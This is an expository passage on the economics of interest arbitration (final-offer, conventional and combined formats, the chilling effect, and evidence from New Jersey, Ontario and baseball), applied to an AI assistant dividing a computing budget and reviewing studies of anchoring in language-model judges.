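Offers in New Jersey fit the theory reasonably well. Bloom and Cavanagh report that in 1982, employers in final-offer cases proposed average raises of 7.2% and unions asked for 9.3%. In conventional cases, the averages were 5.1% and 9.2%. The gap between the two sides was smaller under final offers in every year from 1981 to 1984. But New Jersey uses the conventional format only when both sides agree to it, so the cases may have differed in other ways.

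The gaps between final offers in New Jersey ranged from 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points. Bazerman and Farber assume that negotiators' uncertainty about what the arbitrator considers fair has a standard deviation of 2 points. With that much uncertainty, risk-neutral parties would make offers about 5 points apart. Either the New Jersey negotiators were strongly risk-averse, or they could predict their arbitrators better than Bazerman and Farber assume.

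Differences in risk aversion also affect who wins. If A is risk-neutral and B has r = 0.04, the equilibrium offers are about 37.1 and 57.5. B wins 61% of the time by asking for less, but the average award is only 49.5. Farber proved that the more risk-averse party makes the more reasonable offer, so B's record is not evidence that the assistant favours B. In New Jersey's police disputes, unions won a high proportion of final-offer cases, but Ashenfelter and Bloom found that the arbitrators were impartial and applied the same standards as in conventional cases. They also found that the unions appeared to be much more risk-averse than the employers.

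### When the arbitrator is predictable

If the standard deviation is 2 instead of 10, the contract zone under the conventional format shrinks from 2 units to 0.08. The heads have almost nothing to gain by settling, because they know roughly what the assistant will do. If each head were over-optimistic by only 0.04 units, the zone would disappear.

But parties also find it harder to be over-optimistic about a predictable arbitrator. Farber and Katz expected experience to bring the parties' estimates closer together and make them more accurate, so both the risk and the over-optimism should fall. The net effect on the room for settlement depends on how fast each falls.

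Suppose each head's over-optimism is always 5% of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 10, each is over-optimistic by 0.5 units, and the zone is 2 − 1 = 1 unit wide. With a standard deviation of 2, each is over-optimistic by 0.1 units, and there is no zone because 0.08 − 0.2 = −0.12. The gain from avoiding risk depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it falls faster than over-optimism. Greater predictability would leave the zone intact only if over-optimism fell more than in proportion to the standard deviation.

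Whether there is room to settle then depends on the cost of arbitration. If each head loses just 0.1 units by going to the assistant, the zone in the last example is 0.08 units wide instead of negative. In labour disputes, hearings and fees easily cost that much. Using an assistant that answers in a minute may not, so two department heads could end up referring every disagreement to it even though they know almost exactly what it will decide.

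Real over-optimism may be much larger than 5% of the standard deviation. Bazerman and Farber cite an experiment in which negotiators gave their own final offer, on average, a 68% chance of being chosen by the arbitrator, although only half of all final offers can win. If the offers are 37.5 and 62.5 and B thinks B's own offer has a 68% chance of winning, B must expect the fair figure to average about 54.7. If A is equally wrong in the other direction, d is 4.7, and the heads would not settle unless arbitration cost each of them at least 3.7 units. Bloom and Cavanagh doubt that such errors last, since people who bargain repeatedly should learn from past awards.

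Failing to settle matters less when the arbitrator is predictable. Farber showed that greater uncertainty about the arbitrator widens the contract zone under final-offer arbitration but also pushes the offers apart, so awards are more extreme when talks fail. With a standard deviation of 2, an award is unlikely to be far from what the heads expected. By not settling, they mainly lose the chance to use what only they know, as Farber and Katz point out.

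A shared assistant removes some of the uncertainty that parties to arbitration usually face. Parties to a labour dispute often start bargaining before they know who the arbitrator will be, and Bazerman and Farber cite earlier work showing that arbitrators differ considerably in how much weight they give each factor. A and B know from the start that the assistant will decide. If it also tells them informally what it thinks, they may have very little uncertainty left.

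Farber and Katz advised against such exchanges because they thought an arbitrator who mediated, or passed information to the parties in other ways, would undermine real bargaining. Their formula supports this advice if the parties start with accurate expectations. But suppose each head is over-optimistic by 2 units and the standard deviation is 10, which leaves no contract zone. A preview that removes the over-optimism and reduces the standard deviation to 2 would create a small zone of 0.08. Whether a preview helps depends on whether the heads disagree mainly because they misjudge the assistant or because they have too little to fear from it.

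Predictability also makes the arbitrator's influence harder to see. In Farber and Katz's model, a change in the expected award shifts negotiated settlements by the same amount. If the assistant began favouring longer project plans and B's plans were always longer, the expected fair figure might rise to 55, and the contract zone would then run from 54 to 56. An auditor who compared the assistant's awards with the heads' settlements would find both near 55 and might wrongly conclude that the assistant was neutral.

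### Packages and single issues

Most disputes involve several issues. Michigan's panels decide economic issues one at a time. Under New Jersey's 1977 law for police and firefighters, which Ashenfelter and Bloom describe, an arbitrator in a final-offer case must instead choose between whole economic packages.

Powers derives the equilibrium offers under both rules for two issues. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units of computing budget in each of the next two quarters, and a unit is worth the same in either quarter. The fair figure for each quarter has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The two figures have a correlation of 0.5 because much of the same evidence applies to both.

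If the assistant decides each quarter separately, the heads face two ordinary final-offer contests and offer 37.5 and 62.5 in each. If it chooses between packages, it needs a way to measure how far a package is from its pair of fair figures. Powers uses the straight-line distance on a graph with one issue on each axis. A then offers 39.1 for both quarters and B offers 60.9, so the packages are more moderate than the separate offers.

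In Powers's model, neither side gains by including the kind of extreme demand that Stevens feared. This result depends partly on the model's use of straight-line distance, which squares the error on each issue, so a single outrageous demand counts heavily against the whole package. An assistant that judged each package by a general impression might choose a package that contains such a demand.

Powers also argues that packages give the parties a stronger reason to settle, because the result is riskier. Under the package rule, B's total for the two quarters is either 78.3 or 121.7, with a variance of about 471. That is 50% higher than the 314 that Powers's formula gives for separate decisions, but the formula treats the two decisions as independent, and the fair figures are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the same head wins both quarters two thirds of the time under separate decisions,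 and the variance is about 419. The package rule's variance is then only about 12% higher.

The calculation also assumes that the heads are risk-neutral, so it shows how much risk each rule creates but not how cautious parties would respond. *Final-Offer Arbitration* (Wittman, 1986) gives conditions for an equilibrium with any number of issues when the parties may be risk-averse and hold different beliefs about the arbitrator. Powers reports that a party in that model makes a less extreme offer the more risk-averse it is. Some of the extra risk from packages would probably disappear this way, as it does with a single issue.

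Powers's model assumes that both heads value every unit equally, so it leaves out one of the main attractions of packages, which is that they let parties trade. If A needs most of its computing this quarter and B needs it next quarter, both might prefer an 80-20 split favoring whichever needs more that quarter to an even split in both. A head could put this trade into a package.

### Combined arbitration

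*Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1986) proposed combined arbitration, a procedure that would bring the two offers together. If the fair figure lies between the offers, or if the offers meet or cross, the arbitrator uses the final-offer rule. Otherwise, the arbitrator imposes the fair figure. With offers of 37.5 and 62.5, a fair figure of 53 would give B 62.5, and one of 70 would give B 70.

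Combined arbitration reduces the reward for asking for more. Under the ordinary final-offer rule, raising b helps B in every case that B wins. Under combined arbitration, a fair figure above b becomes the award whatever B asked for, so a higher offer helps only when the fair figure is between the midpoint and b. Starting from offers of 37.5 and 62.5, the chance of this is 39%, so B gains 0.39 units on average by asking for one more unit. B still loses about 0.5 units on average because the higher offer moves the midpoint, so B does better to ask for less.

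The same is true when the offers are closer. At 45 and 55, asking for one more unit gains B 0.19 and loses B 0.20. Because the bell curve is highest at the midpoint, the loss exceeds the gain until the offers meet at 50. Armstrong shows that parties who dislike risk also converge, provided their preferences mirror each other.

Combined arbitration would be very risky for the parties if their offers did not converge. It removes moderate awards, as the final-offer rule does, but keeps the extreme ones. If the offers stayed at 37.5 and 62.5, the variance of the award would be about 191, compared with 157 under the final-offer rule and 100 under the conventional format. The parties can avoid all of this risk by making the same offer.

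However, the pressure to converge becomes very weak as the offers approach each other. With offers at 45 and 55, B gains less than a hundredth of a unit by conceding one unit. If B over-optimistically expected the fair figure to average 52, B would do better to ask for more than 55. The prediction of convergence is therefore fragile. When Dickinson tested combined arbitration in a laboratory, it had the highest dispute rate of the three procedures.

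Convergence would also have a drawback. If both heads offered 50, the assistant would have to award 50 even if it judged from the evidence that 65 was fair. Its judgment would affect the result only through what the heads expected of it when they made their offers.

Bringing offers closer together does not reliably make awards less extreme. Armstrong analyses a rule that sets the award at twice the nearer offer minus the further one. Under this rule, risk-neutral parties reduce the gap between their offers by two thirds, so A would offer 45.8 and B would offer 54.2. If B won, the award would be 2 × 54.2 − 45.8, or about 62.5, the same as under the ordinary final-offer rule.

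## Whether arbitrators split the difference

Under the conventional format, the heads gain by exaggerating only if the assistant gives some weight to their requests. The usual argument against conventional arbitration assumes that arbitrators give weight to the two sides' positions.

An arbitrator splits the difference when it chooses an award between the parties' positions because of those positions rather than the evidence. Suppose A asks for 40, B asks for 60, and the assistant sets x at 50. It may have averaged the two requests, or it may have judged from project plans and past usage that 50 was fair, and the heads may have expected this and placed their requests on either side. The two explanations predict different awards only if a request changes while the evidence stays the same. If B had asked for 80, an assistant that averages would have set x at 60, while one that follows the evidence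 would still have set it at 50.

### Why awards in the middle prove little

Farber (1981) argued in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration* that the parties base their positions on the award they expect, rather than the arbitrator basing the award on their positions. Suppose the assistant awards what the evidence supports in three budget disputes, which is 35, 50 and 65, and the heads know roughly what to expect. They might ask for 25 and 45 in the first dispute, 40 and 60 in the second, and 55 and 75 in the third. Every award then falls exactly halfway between the requests, even if the assistant never looked at them.

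An assistant that only averaged the requests would have produced the same three awards. Collecting more disputes of this kind wouldn't help us tell whether the assistant was only averaging, because the evidence moves the requests and the awards together.

If arbitrators simply averaged the two sides' offers, the offers would move apart without limit. Actual offers in conventional arbitration are typically no more than a few percentage points apart, which is evidence against pure averaging but doesn't show that arbitrators ignore offers altogether. Farber accepted that an arbitrator who responds to the parties' demands can discourage them from making concessions, and proposed a procedure that would keep negotiating positions from affecting the award.

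### A weighted average of facts and offers

Farber and Bazerman (1984), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, treat the award as a compromise between the evidence and the offers. In simplified form,

award = γ × fair figure + (1 − γ) × midpoint of the offers.

The arbitrator ignores the offers if γ is 1, and ignores the facts and splits the difference if γ is 0. With a fair figure of 53, requests of 40 and 80, and a γ of 0.8, the assistant would set x at 0.8 × 53 + 0.2 × 60, or 54.4.

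Farber and Bazerman derive the formula from the arbitrator's wish to be hired again. In New Jersey's police and fire disputes, each side receives a list of seven arbitrators, strikes out three and ranks the rest. An arbitrator who wants more work therefore has to avoid awards that either side finds unacceptable, and also needs a reputation for following the facts. If y is the award, the arbitrator can balance these aims by minimising

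γ(y − fair figure)² + (1 − γ)(y − midpoint)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weighted average.

They also expect γ to rise with the gap between the offers. Close offers suggest that the parties nearly agree, so an award far from both would satisfy neither party, while distant offers are weaker evidence of what the parties would accept. This limits how much a party can gain by exaggerating, because a more extreme offer moves the midpoint but also reduces the midpoint's weight.

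### New Jersey's two formats

New Jersey used the same panel of arbitrators for conventional and final-offer cases, which let Ashenfelter and Bloom test for splitting without seeing the offers in the conventional cases.

In final-offer arbitration, giving weight to the offers doesn't change which one an arbitrator picks. It moves the arbitrator's fair figure part of the way toward the midpoint between the offers but never past it, so the same offer remains closer. Ashenfelter and Bloom could therefore estimate the mean and standard deviation of arbitrators' fair figures from how often employers won at different midpoints. If conventional arbitrators ignore the offers, their awards should have the same mean and standard deviation.

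The table shows both sets of estimates, in percentage points of pay.

| Year | Mean, from final-offer choices | Mean, conventional awards | Standard deviation, from final-offer choices | Standard deviation, conventional awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 1979 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1980 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance in all three years. The 1980 figures also count against pure splitting. Final offers that year averaged 5.7% for employers and 8.5% for unions, with a midpoint of 7.1%. If the offers in the conventional cases were similar, averaging them would have produced raises of about 7.1%, not 8.3%.

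The test is much worse at detecting partial splitting. Bloom (1988), in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes*, notes that offers probably follow the facts of each case, so awards that give the offers some weight could have nearly the same distribution as awards that give them none. The match also failed in some versions of the analysis that accounted for local incomes, previous salaries, taxes and municipal debt. Ashenfelter and Bloom attributed this to small samples of only 20 to 47 conventional cases a year.

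In the 1978 data, unions that asked for more won more often, which no version of the model predicts. Ashenfelter and Bloom attribute this to confusion in the law's first year, when employers argued that a cap on municipal spending also applied to police pay.

### Arbitrators judging invented disputes

Researchers can separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the offers by inventing the disputes. Farber and Bazerman mailed 25 short wage cases to 584 arbitrators, and 64 of them sent back usable answers, totaling 1,522 decisions. The cases differed in the inflation rate, raises in comparable contracts, local wages, the present wage, the company's finances and the two final offers, which the researchers set independently of the facts. For each case, the arbitrators gave a conventional award and then chose between the offers.

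In one case, a broadcasting company in fair financial health paid $8.44 an hour. Similar workers in the town earned $8.31, raises in comparable contracts were about 8%, and inflation was 11%. The company offered 1.4% and the union asked for 13.2%.

Farber and Bazerman estimated the weight on the facts as

γ = 0.75 + 1.69 × gap,

where a gap of one percentage point counts as 0.01. The weight was therefore about 0.77 when the offers were one point apart and 0.95 when they were 12 points apart. For the broadcasting company, the estimates imply a fair raise of about 8.5% and an award of about 8.3%, although the midpoint of the offers was 7.3%. The employer's offer counted about twice as much as the union's, for no clear reason.

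Estimates of what the arbitrators considered fair were almost the same whether they were based on final-offer choices or on conventional awards. The two estimates differed by more than chance would explain in only four of the 25 cases. This supports the idea that arbitrators form a view of what is fair before they consider what the format allows.

*Arbitrator Decision Making* (Bazerman and Farber, 1985) concluded from an earlier analysis of conventional awards in these cases that arbitrators don't simply split the difference, but that parties can influence awards somewhat through their offers.

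The estimated weights probably understate this influence, because the estimate of γ comes only from awards between the two offers. Bloom objects that this leaves out some of the best evidence that offers matter. In 389 decisions, about a quarter of the total, the award exactly equalled one of the offers. Farber and Bazerman think this happened mostly when both offers were too high or too low for the facts and the arbitrator was reluctant to go outside the range. An assistant with the same reluctance would treat B's request as a ceiling. If it considered 70 fair but B had asked for 60, it would award 60. Another 196 awards fell outside the range, so arbitrators differed on this.

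### Bloom's contrary result

Bloom ran a similar experiment with more detailed cases and got nearly the opposite result. He prepared files from four real police disputes in New Jersey, with each side's arguments, supporting statistics and the state's criteria for an award. He noticed that the arguments in such files never pointed to one exact figure, so he could change the final offers slightly without making the arguments look wrong. He then gave different arbitrators the same file with different offers.

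In one version of the North Bergen case, the employer offered no raise and the union asked for 14%. The awards averaged 7.0%. When the union asked for 9% instead, the awards averaged 4.3%. Only nine arbitrators judged these two versions, but average awards generally rose with the midpoint between the two sides' positions in the other three cities too.

Across all 55 decisions, a one-point increase in the midpoint raised the award by 0.88 points. The standard error was 0.28, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 1.4 points. Bloom found no sign that arbitrators gave less weight to offers that were further apart. He concluded that they tend to split the difference, though only eight awards fell exactly at the midpoint.

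Bazerman and Farber replied that Bloom had underestimated the influence of the facts. The offers in his cases came from real disputes, so they reflected the facts, and the facts could influence an award through the offers. This is a fair objection to the claim that arbitrators paid little attention to the facts, but it doesn't explain the 0.88, because arbitrators who read identical files about North Bergen gave different awards when the offers changed.

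A better explanation for the disagreement may be that arbitrators treat a believable offer as information. In Bloom's files, each offer came with supporting arguments, and an arbitrator could reasonably infer what the parties would accept. In Farber and Bazerman's cases, the offers were unrelated to the facts and sometimes looked absurd beside them. If this is right, the weight arbitrators give an offer depends on how much it seems to reveal, so no single weight describes arbitrators in general.

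The arbitrators in both experiments were unpaid, and their awards didn't affect anyone's wages. Bloom considered whether they had averaged the offers to save effort, but thought it unlikely because almost all of them used the facts of the case to justify their awards. But they could have started from the midpoint and found reasons for it afterwards.

### Do language models compromise?

Bloom gives three reasons an arbitrator might compromise mechanically: to look fair and be hired again, to save effort, and to use the information in the parties' offers. A language model has no fees to protect, but the requests it receives may be just as informative as those offers, and it may have learned to compromise from human writing or from training that rewards answers people like.

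No study appears to have isolated the effect, which would require varying two parties' numerical demands while keeping the facts of their dispute fixed. Several experiments from 2026 test something similar.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing personas with equal authority. In one of eight pairs, the model had to be both a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. The models then answered ordinary questions, and another model classified the answers. The models took one side in 45% of answers, compromised in 30%, presented the two views separately in 23% and refused in 2%.

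Compromises often leaned toward one persona. The classifying model put 35% of them closer to one persona than the other, and a second model put 54% in that category. For the buyer and seller, 62% of compromises leaned toward the buyer. Models more often kept the two views separate when the prompt described two distinct personas, and more often took a side when it merged their traits into one description. These results suggest that models don't automatically choose a midpoint, but the models weren't given competing figures they could average.

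### Anchors and advocates

Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has just seen. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by asking eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a previous score that the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4.

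Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose average fell by only 0.01. In further tests on one model and one task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the added information reduced the overall effect.

In a closer look at selected models, adding the information mattered much more than the size of the previous score. If models treated demands the same way, B would gain by stating a figure but little more by asking for 90 instead of 70. The weighted-average formula would then describe the assistant poorly. However, a previous score looks like another judge's opinion, while a demand comes from someone who wants to win. The added information also included more than the score, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number.

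In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested whether an irrelevant number affects sentencing. They told Jev, a model that returns structured decisions instead of text, the sum of two dice and then asked it to sentence a shoplifter to between three and nine months. The average sentence was 0.30 months longer after a sum of 9 than after a sum of 3. The difference was 2.53 months in an earlier experiment with human legal professionals, although they had a different case and rolled the dice themselves.

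A model can also ignore information that should not affect its decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment on 31 American federal judges. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges.

A party's statement can still change the result. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) compares the verdicts of AI jurors with and without a statement from the defendant. The statement changed 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts and 31% of Grok-4.3's. For Grok-4.3, 19% of all verdicts became more lenient and 12% became harsher.

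A defendant's statement comes from only one party, and hearing two opposing pleas may affect a judge differently. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave model judges arguments from two advocates in 15 appeals that had divided real judges. They varied the quality of the advocates to see whether the better one won regardless of the merits, and found that how persuadable the models appeared depended on whether the models heard one advocate or two. But one side had to win each appeal, so the model judges could not split the difference.

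### A test with the computing budget

Bloom's method would work well for the two department heads. An experimenter could write one file with their project plans, past usage and deadlines, and give it to the assistant many times, each time in a new conversation. Some runs would include no requests, to establish the fair figure. The others would include requests that the experimenter chose at random. The results would then fit an equation of the form

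x = c + pa + qb,

where a and b are the requests of A and B. The file never changes, so the constant c captures the effect of the facts. An assistant that ignores requests would have p and q of 0, and one that splits the difference would have 0.5 for each. Their sum is the total weight on the requests, or 1 − γ.

Suppose the assistant sets x at 53 when it sees no requests and at 52.4 when A asks for 40 and B asks for 60. If B asks for 80 instead, the assistant sets x at 54.4. B gains 2 units by asking for 20 more, so q is 0.1. If A's requests have the same effect, the total weight is 0.2.

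The midpoint of the two requests must sometimes differ from the fair figure of 53, because otherwise the assistant would set x at 53 whatever weight it used. The experimenter should also vary the midpoint and the gap between the requests separately, to see whether the assistant discounts requests that are far apart. A few pairs, such as 30 and 45, should lie entirely below 53, to see whether the assistant will give B more than B asked for.

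Such a test could be far more precise than Bloom's. If answers to identical prompts had a standard deviation of 3 units and the midpoints had one of 10, 400 runs would estimate the total weight with a standard error of about 0.015. One file might be unusual, though, so the experimenter would need to repeat the test with files that support different splits.

Two more versions would help explain any weight the assistant gives to the requests. In the first, the same numbers would appear in the file as ticket numbers instead of requests. If they still moved x, the cause would be anchoring. In the second, the assistant would read that a random draw had set both requests, so they would carry no information about what either head needs. If the requests still moved x but the ticket numbers did not, the assistant would be splitting the difference in the strict sense.

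## The chilling effect

If an assistant gives weight to the heads' requests, each head has a reason to stop conceding once a settlement looks doubtful, and this loss of concessions is called the chilling effect.

Researchers can seldom see the offers negotiators make in private, so they usually look at the dispute rate instead. But arbitration can raise the dispute rate for reasons other than the chilling effect.

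One reason arbitration can chill bargaining is that the parties lose less by failing to agree. Suppose departments A and B must divide a computing budget, and neither gets any computing if they can't agree. B might then accept 35 units if A refused to offer more. If an AI assistant will divide the budget when they disagree, B can expect about 50 units without an agreement and will turn down 35, even if the assistant never learns what either department head asked for.

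Arbitration also leaves room for over-optimism, which can cause disputes even if neither head hopes to influence the award.

Each cause has its own remedy. Hiding the heads' earlier requests from the assistant would remove the chilling effect but wouldn't make disputes more expensive or expectations more accurate. A fee for each decision would discourage cheap disputes, and a preview of the likely decision would reduce over-optimism.

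*Interest Arbitration Impasse Rates* (Ricketson, 2013) also excludes political pressure from the definition of the chilling effect. A union negotiator who can't persuade the members to ratify a realistic contract may prefer to have an arbitrator impose the same terms. This adds to the dispute rate, but the negotiator isn't holding out for a better award.

The classic argument for final-offer arbitration has four premises: arbitrators split the difference, the parties expect them to, the parties therefore withhold concessions, and final-offer arbitration removes their reason to do so. The evidence on splitting is mixed, though offers do seem to influence awards somewhat. The other three premises are about how the parties behave, and most tests of them have been laboratory experiments.

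### Awards drawn by a computer

Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, had pairs of people bargain over money, with a computer as the arbitrator. The computer drew its fair figures from the same distribution under each arbitration format, which kept the underlying uncertainty the same. Without arbitration, a pair that failed to agree lost all the money.

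Arbitration made disputes much more common. The dispute rate was 11% without arbitration and 34% under a conventional format, according to Kritikos (2005) in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*. The rate under final-offer arbitration was at least as high as under the conventional format. But as Stevens predicted, pairs under the conventional format had fewer disputes when the awards varied more. Ashenfelter and colleagues found that their dispute rates generally matched those in comparable real negotiations.

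Dickinson pointed out a problem with the comparison between formats. Participants in the conventional format saw a list of 100 past fair figures, while those in the final-offer format saw past pairs of offers and which one had won. An award under final offers can never be more extreme than the offers, so the second list may have made the arbitrator look more predictable and given those participants less reason to settle.

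Dickinson therefore ran an experiment in which everyone saw the same kind of list. Forty-eight pairs of students bargained over $2 in each of 20 two-minute rounds. Each pair played five rounds without arbitration and five each under conventional, final-offer and combined arbitration.

Disputes were least common without arbitration. Among the three arbitration formats, they were least common under conventional arbitration and most common under combined arbitration. Theory predicts the reverse order for risk-averse parties with accurate expectations. Offers were no closer under combined arbitration than under the ordinary final-offer rule, although combined arbitration should have brought them together. It is less certain that conventional arbitration led to fewer disputes than final-offer arbitration, since the difference was statistically significant in only one of three analyses.

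Dickinson thinks over-optimism explains the ranking. In related experiments, participants who wanted a low number expected the computer's fair figure to average 466, and those who wanted a high number expected 524. The true average was 500, with a standard deviation of 60. Relative to the spread, these errors are like each department head being over-optimistic by about 5 units.

Over-optimism of that size explains why combined arbitration did badly. Suppose B expects the fair figure to average 55, and the offers are 37.5 and 62.5. B then expects an average award of 55 under conventional arbitration, 55.9 under combined arbitration and 54.8 under final-offer arbitration, so B will hold out for more under the combined rules. Over-optimism makes final-offer arbitration more attractive to B than conventional arbitration only if the offers are slightly further apart. With offers of 35 and 65,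 B would expect 55.7 under final-offer arbitration. But offers in the experiments averaged about 2.5 standard deviations apart, as 37.5 and 62.5 are, so over-optimism doesn't clearly account for the extra disputes under final-offer arbitration.

Dickinson (2014), in *Alternative dispute resolution*, describes more direct evidence that better information reduces disputes. In experiments, pairs who received a non-binding recommendation before arbitration had fewer disputes than other pairs, even when the arbitrator later ignored the recommendation. The chilling effect does not easily explain this, because the recommendation did not change how offers affected the award. It may have corrected the parties' expectations or given them an obvious figure to agree on.

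### Changing the final-offer rule

Amended final-offer arbitration also discourages extreme offers, by penalising the loser for them. The party whose offer is nearer to the fair figure still wins, but the award is as far from the fair figure as the loser's offer was, on the opposite side. If A asks for 40, B asks for 60 and the assistant considers 53 fair, B wins and receives 2 × 53 − 40, or 66. If A had asked for 45, B would still have won but received only 61.

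Deck, Farmer and Zeng (2004), in *Amended Final Offer Arbitration is Promising*, tested this rule on students who divided 100 experimental dollars. The students first used the procedure for 15 rounds in which they could not negotiate. In each of the next ten rounds they had one minute to bargain, and arbitration cost each party 15 experimental dollars if they failed to agree. Under the amended rule 93% of pairs settled, compared with 75% under ordinary final offers.

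With those costs, risk-neutral parties with accurate expectations would both prefer any split between 35–65 and 65–35 to arbitration. Yet a quarter of the pairs under ordinary final offers failed to agree, even though they had practised the procedure and both sides knew the computer's odds.

Deck, Farmer and Zeng (2007), in *Amended final-offer arbitration over an uncertain value*, made one party's payoff uncertain and found that the amended rule again did better than ordinary final-offer arbitration, but was only weakly better than conventional arbitration.

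### Human arbitrators who see the offers

Kritikos objects that experiments with random awards can't test the classic argument. Nobody can influence a random draw by refusing to concede, so the participants had no motive to refuse. If disputes still became more common, something else must have caused the increase.

The obvious candidate explanation for the chilling effect is that bargainers lose less by failing to agree under arbitration. In *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, Bolton and Katok (1998) designed their arbitrator so that both sides always had a reason to settle. It gave each bargainer an average of 45 chips out of 100, and never more than 50, so an even split was better for both. Without arbitration, a failure to agree left both with nothing. Disputes were still more common with the arbitrator, according to Kritikos. A bargainer who held out for 60 instead of accepting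 an even split risked losing about five chips with the arbitrator and 50 without it.

Kritikos used people as arbitrators to restore the motive for chilling. In each of three conditions, 50 pairs of students made alternating offers on how to split 259 units, worth about €13. The first two offers were free, and each later round cost the pair 10 units. When talks failed, a graduate student read the record of offers and decided the split. The graduate students received the same payment whatever they awarded.

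| | No arbitration | Conventional | Final-offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in dispute | 8% | 34% | 14% |
| Average opening demand, out of 259 | 180 | 192 | about 180 |
| Negotiations ending in a voluntary equal split | 38% | 54% | 78% |

Final-offer arbitration more than halved the dispute rate compared with conventional arbitration, a drop too large to plausibly be due to chance. Calling the arbitrator cost 10 units under both formats, so fees can't explain the drop.

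The participants also seem to have expected the arbitrators to compromise. Under the conventional format, 12 of the 17 disputes were between someone with a high opening demand and someone with a more moderate one. The high demander called in the arbitrator in nine of those 12, and the arbitrators gave the high demander more than half in 11, usually by roughly splitting the difference. Under final offers, the moderate party called in the arbitrator in five of the seven disputes, and the arbitrators always chose the offer nearer to an equal split. The numbers are small, but the difference in who asked for arbitration was statistically significant.

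The evidence that people withheld concessions is weaker. Participants conceded about 10 units per round under the conventional format, the same as without arbitration, and only one person demanded the whole sum. The main change was that more people opened with a very high demand. Kritikos calls this a "modified chilling effect".

Many of the extra disputes seem to have come from moderate bargainers who stopped giving in. Without arbitration, all but one of the moderate bargainers who faced a high demander accepted less than half. In unequal settlements, the party with the higher demand received about 59% on average. With a conventional arbitrator available, two thirds of the pairs with a moderate bargainer and a high demander ended in dispute. In the 11 awards that favoured the high demander, they received about 58% on average. Moderate bargainers therefore gained little by refusing, but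 they no longer lost everything if they did, so this looks more like the effect of making disputes less damaging than like chilling.

Final offers worked well in this experiment partly because the fair result was so obvious. The arbitrators knew only the sum and the record of offers, so a bargainer could guess that the offer nearer to half would win. Crawford proved that final offers should meet in such a case. Ashenfelter and colleagues, and Dickinson, had designed their experiments to make an equal split less obvious. In a real pay or budget dispute, the parties would also have facts to argue about.

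### Arbitration and the right to strike in Ontario

In Ontario, some groups of employees could strike, while the law required arbitration for others, including police, firefighters and health care workers. Records of 42,926 negotiations there from 1984 to 1993 show that bargaining units under compulsory arbitration reached an impasse 8.7 to 21.7 percent more often than those with the right to strike. An impasse here means a strike, an arbitration or a law ordering strikers back to work.

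This agrees with most earlier work. Rose and Piczak say in *Settlement Rates and Settlement Stages in Compulsory Interest Arbitration* that many studies report lower settlement rates under arbitration than in systems that allow strikes.

Selection could explain part of the gap in Ontario. The government required arbitration for services it considered essential, and negotiations there may be harder for reasons unrelated to arbitration. Public budgets were also under pressure in these years, while many of the units that could strike were in private firms. The difference persisted after adjustments for union, occupation, size of bargaining unit and several other factors. But these adjustments are limited because some occupations had no comparable workers who could strike. Hospital clerks can be compared with clerks elsewhere who were allowed to strike, but no firefighters in Ontario had that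 right.

Failures to settle were especially common in hospitals. Centralised bargaining, in which one set of talks covers many employers, appeared to contribute to these failures as well as arbitration did. Central negotiators may find it hard to deal with local problems, whatever happens if talks fail.

Studies can also miscode the law that governed a negotiation. Bolton and Katok describe a dispute over an influential study of Canadian contracts by Janet Currie and Sheena McConnell. Critics argued that the study had misclassified the procedure in more than 30% of public-sector negotiations, although its main results held after they reclassified the cases.

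Even if selection explained none of the gap, the Ontario figures would not isolate the chilling effect. A strike costs employees their wages and disrupts the employer's work, so both sides usually lose much less by going to arbitration. The gap reflects this difference as well as any chilling and any over-optimism. The figures also can't show whether final offers would have helped, because they compare arbitration with strikes.

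In Ontario, however, easier access to arbitration may have led to more voluntary agreements at newly unionised workplaces. Riddell, in *Labor Law and Reaching a First Collective Agreement*, found that the share of these workplaces reaching a first contract was 8 to 14 percentage points higher when arbitration was automatic than when access was more restricted. The share with a contract imposed by an arbitrator was only 2 to 4 points higher, so at least half of the additional contracts were voluntary. The reforms also changed other labour laws, which may account for some of the difference. But the result makes sense if some employers had been stalling in the hope that the new union would collapse, since easier access to arbitration would make stalling less useful and settlement more attractive.

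### Baseball salaries

Most baseball salary negotiations that could go to arbitration end in agreement, and supporters of final-offer arbitration often credit the format. But baseball has no comparable group of players under conventional arbitration, so its settlement rate can't show how much the format contributes.

Baseball does offer a good test of why talks fail. Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) point out in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* that players' statistics and the salaries of similar players are public. If private information were the main cause of disputes, baseball should have few of them. Deck and colleagues cite an analysis of these negotiations that rejected private information as the reason they fail.

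Over-optimism fits better. Dickinson cites a study that used players' characteristics to predict salary offers and found that the actual offers were more optimistic than predicted. Inexperienced negotiators were more over-optimistic than experienced ones.

Offers in cases that reach a hearing can be far apart. The gap between Reggie Jackson's offer and his club's was about 30% of the midpoint in 1974 and 18% in 1975. These figures probably overstate the usual gap, because negotiators whose offers are close can more easily settle before a hearing.

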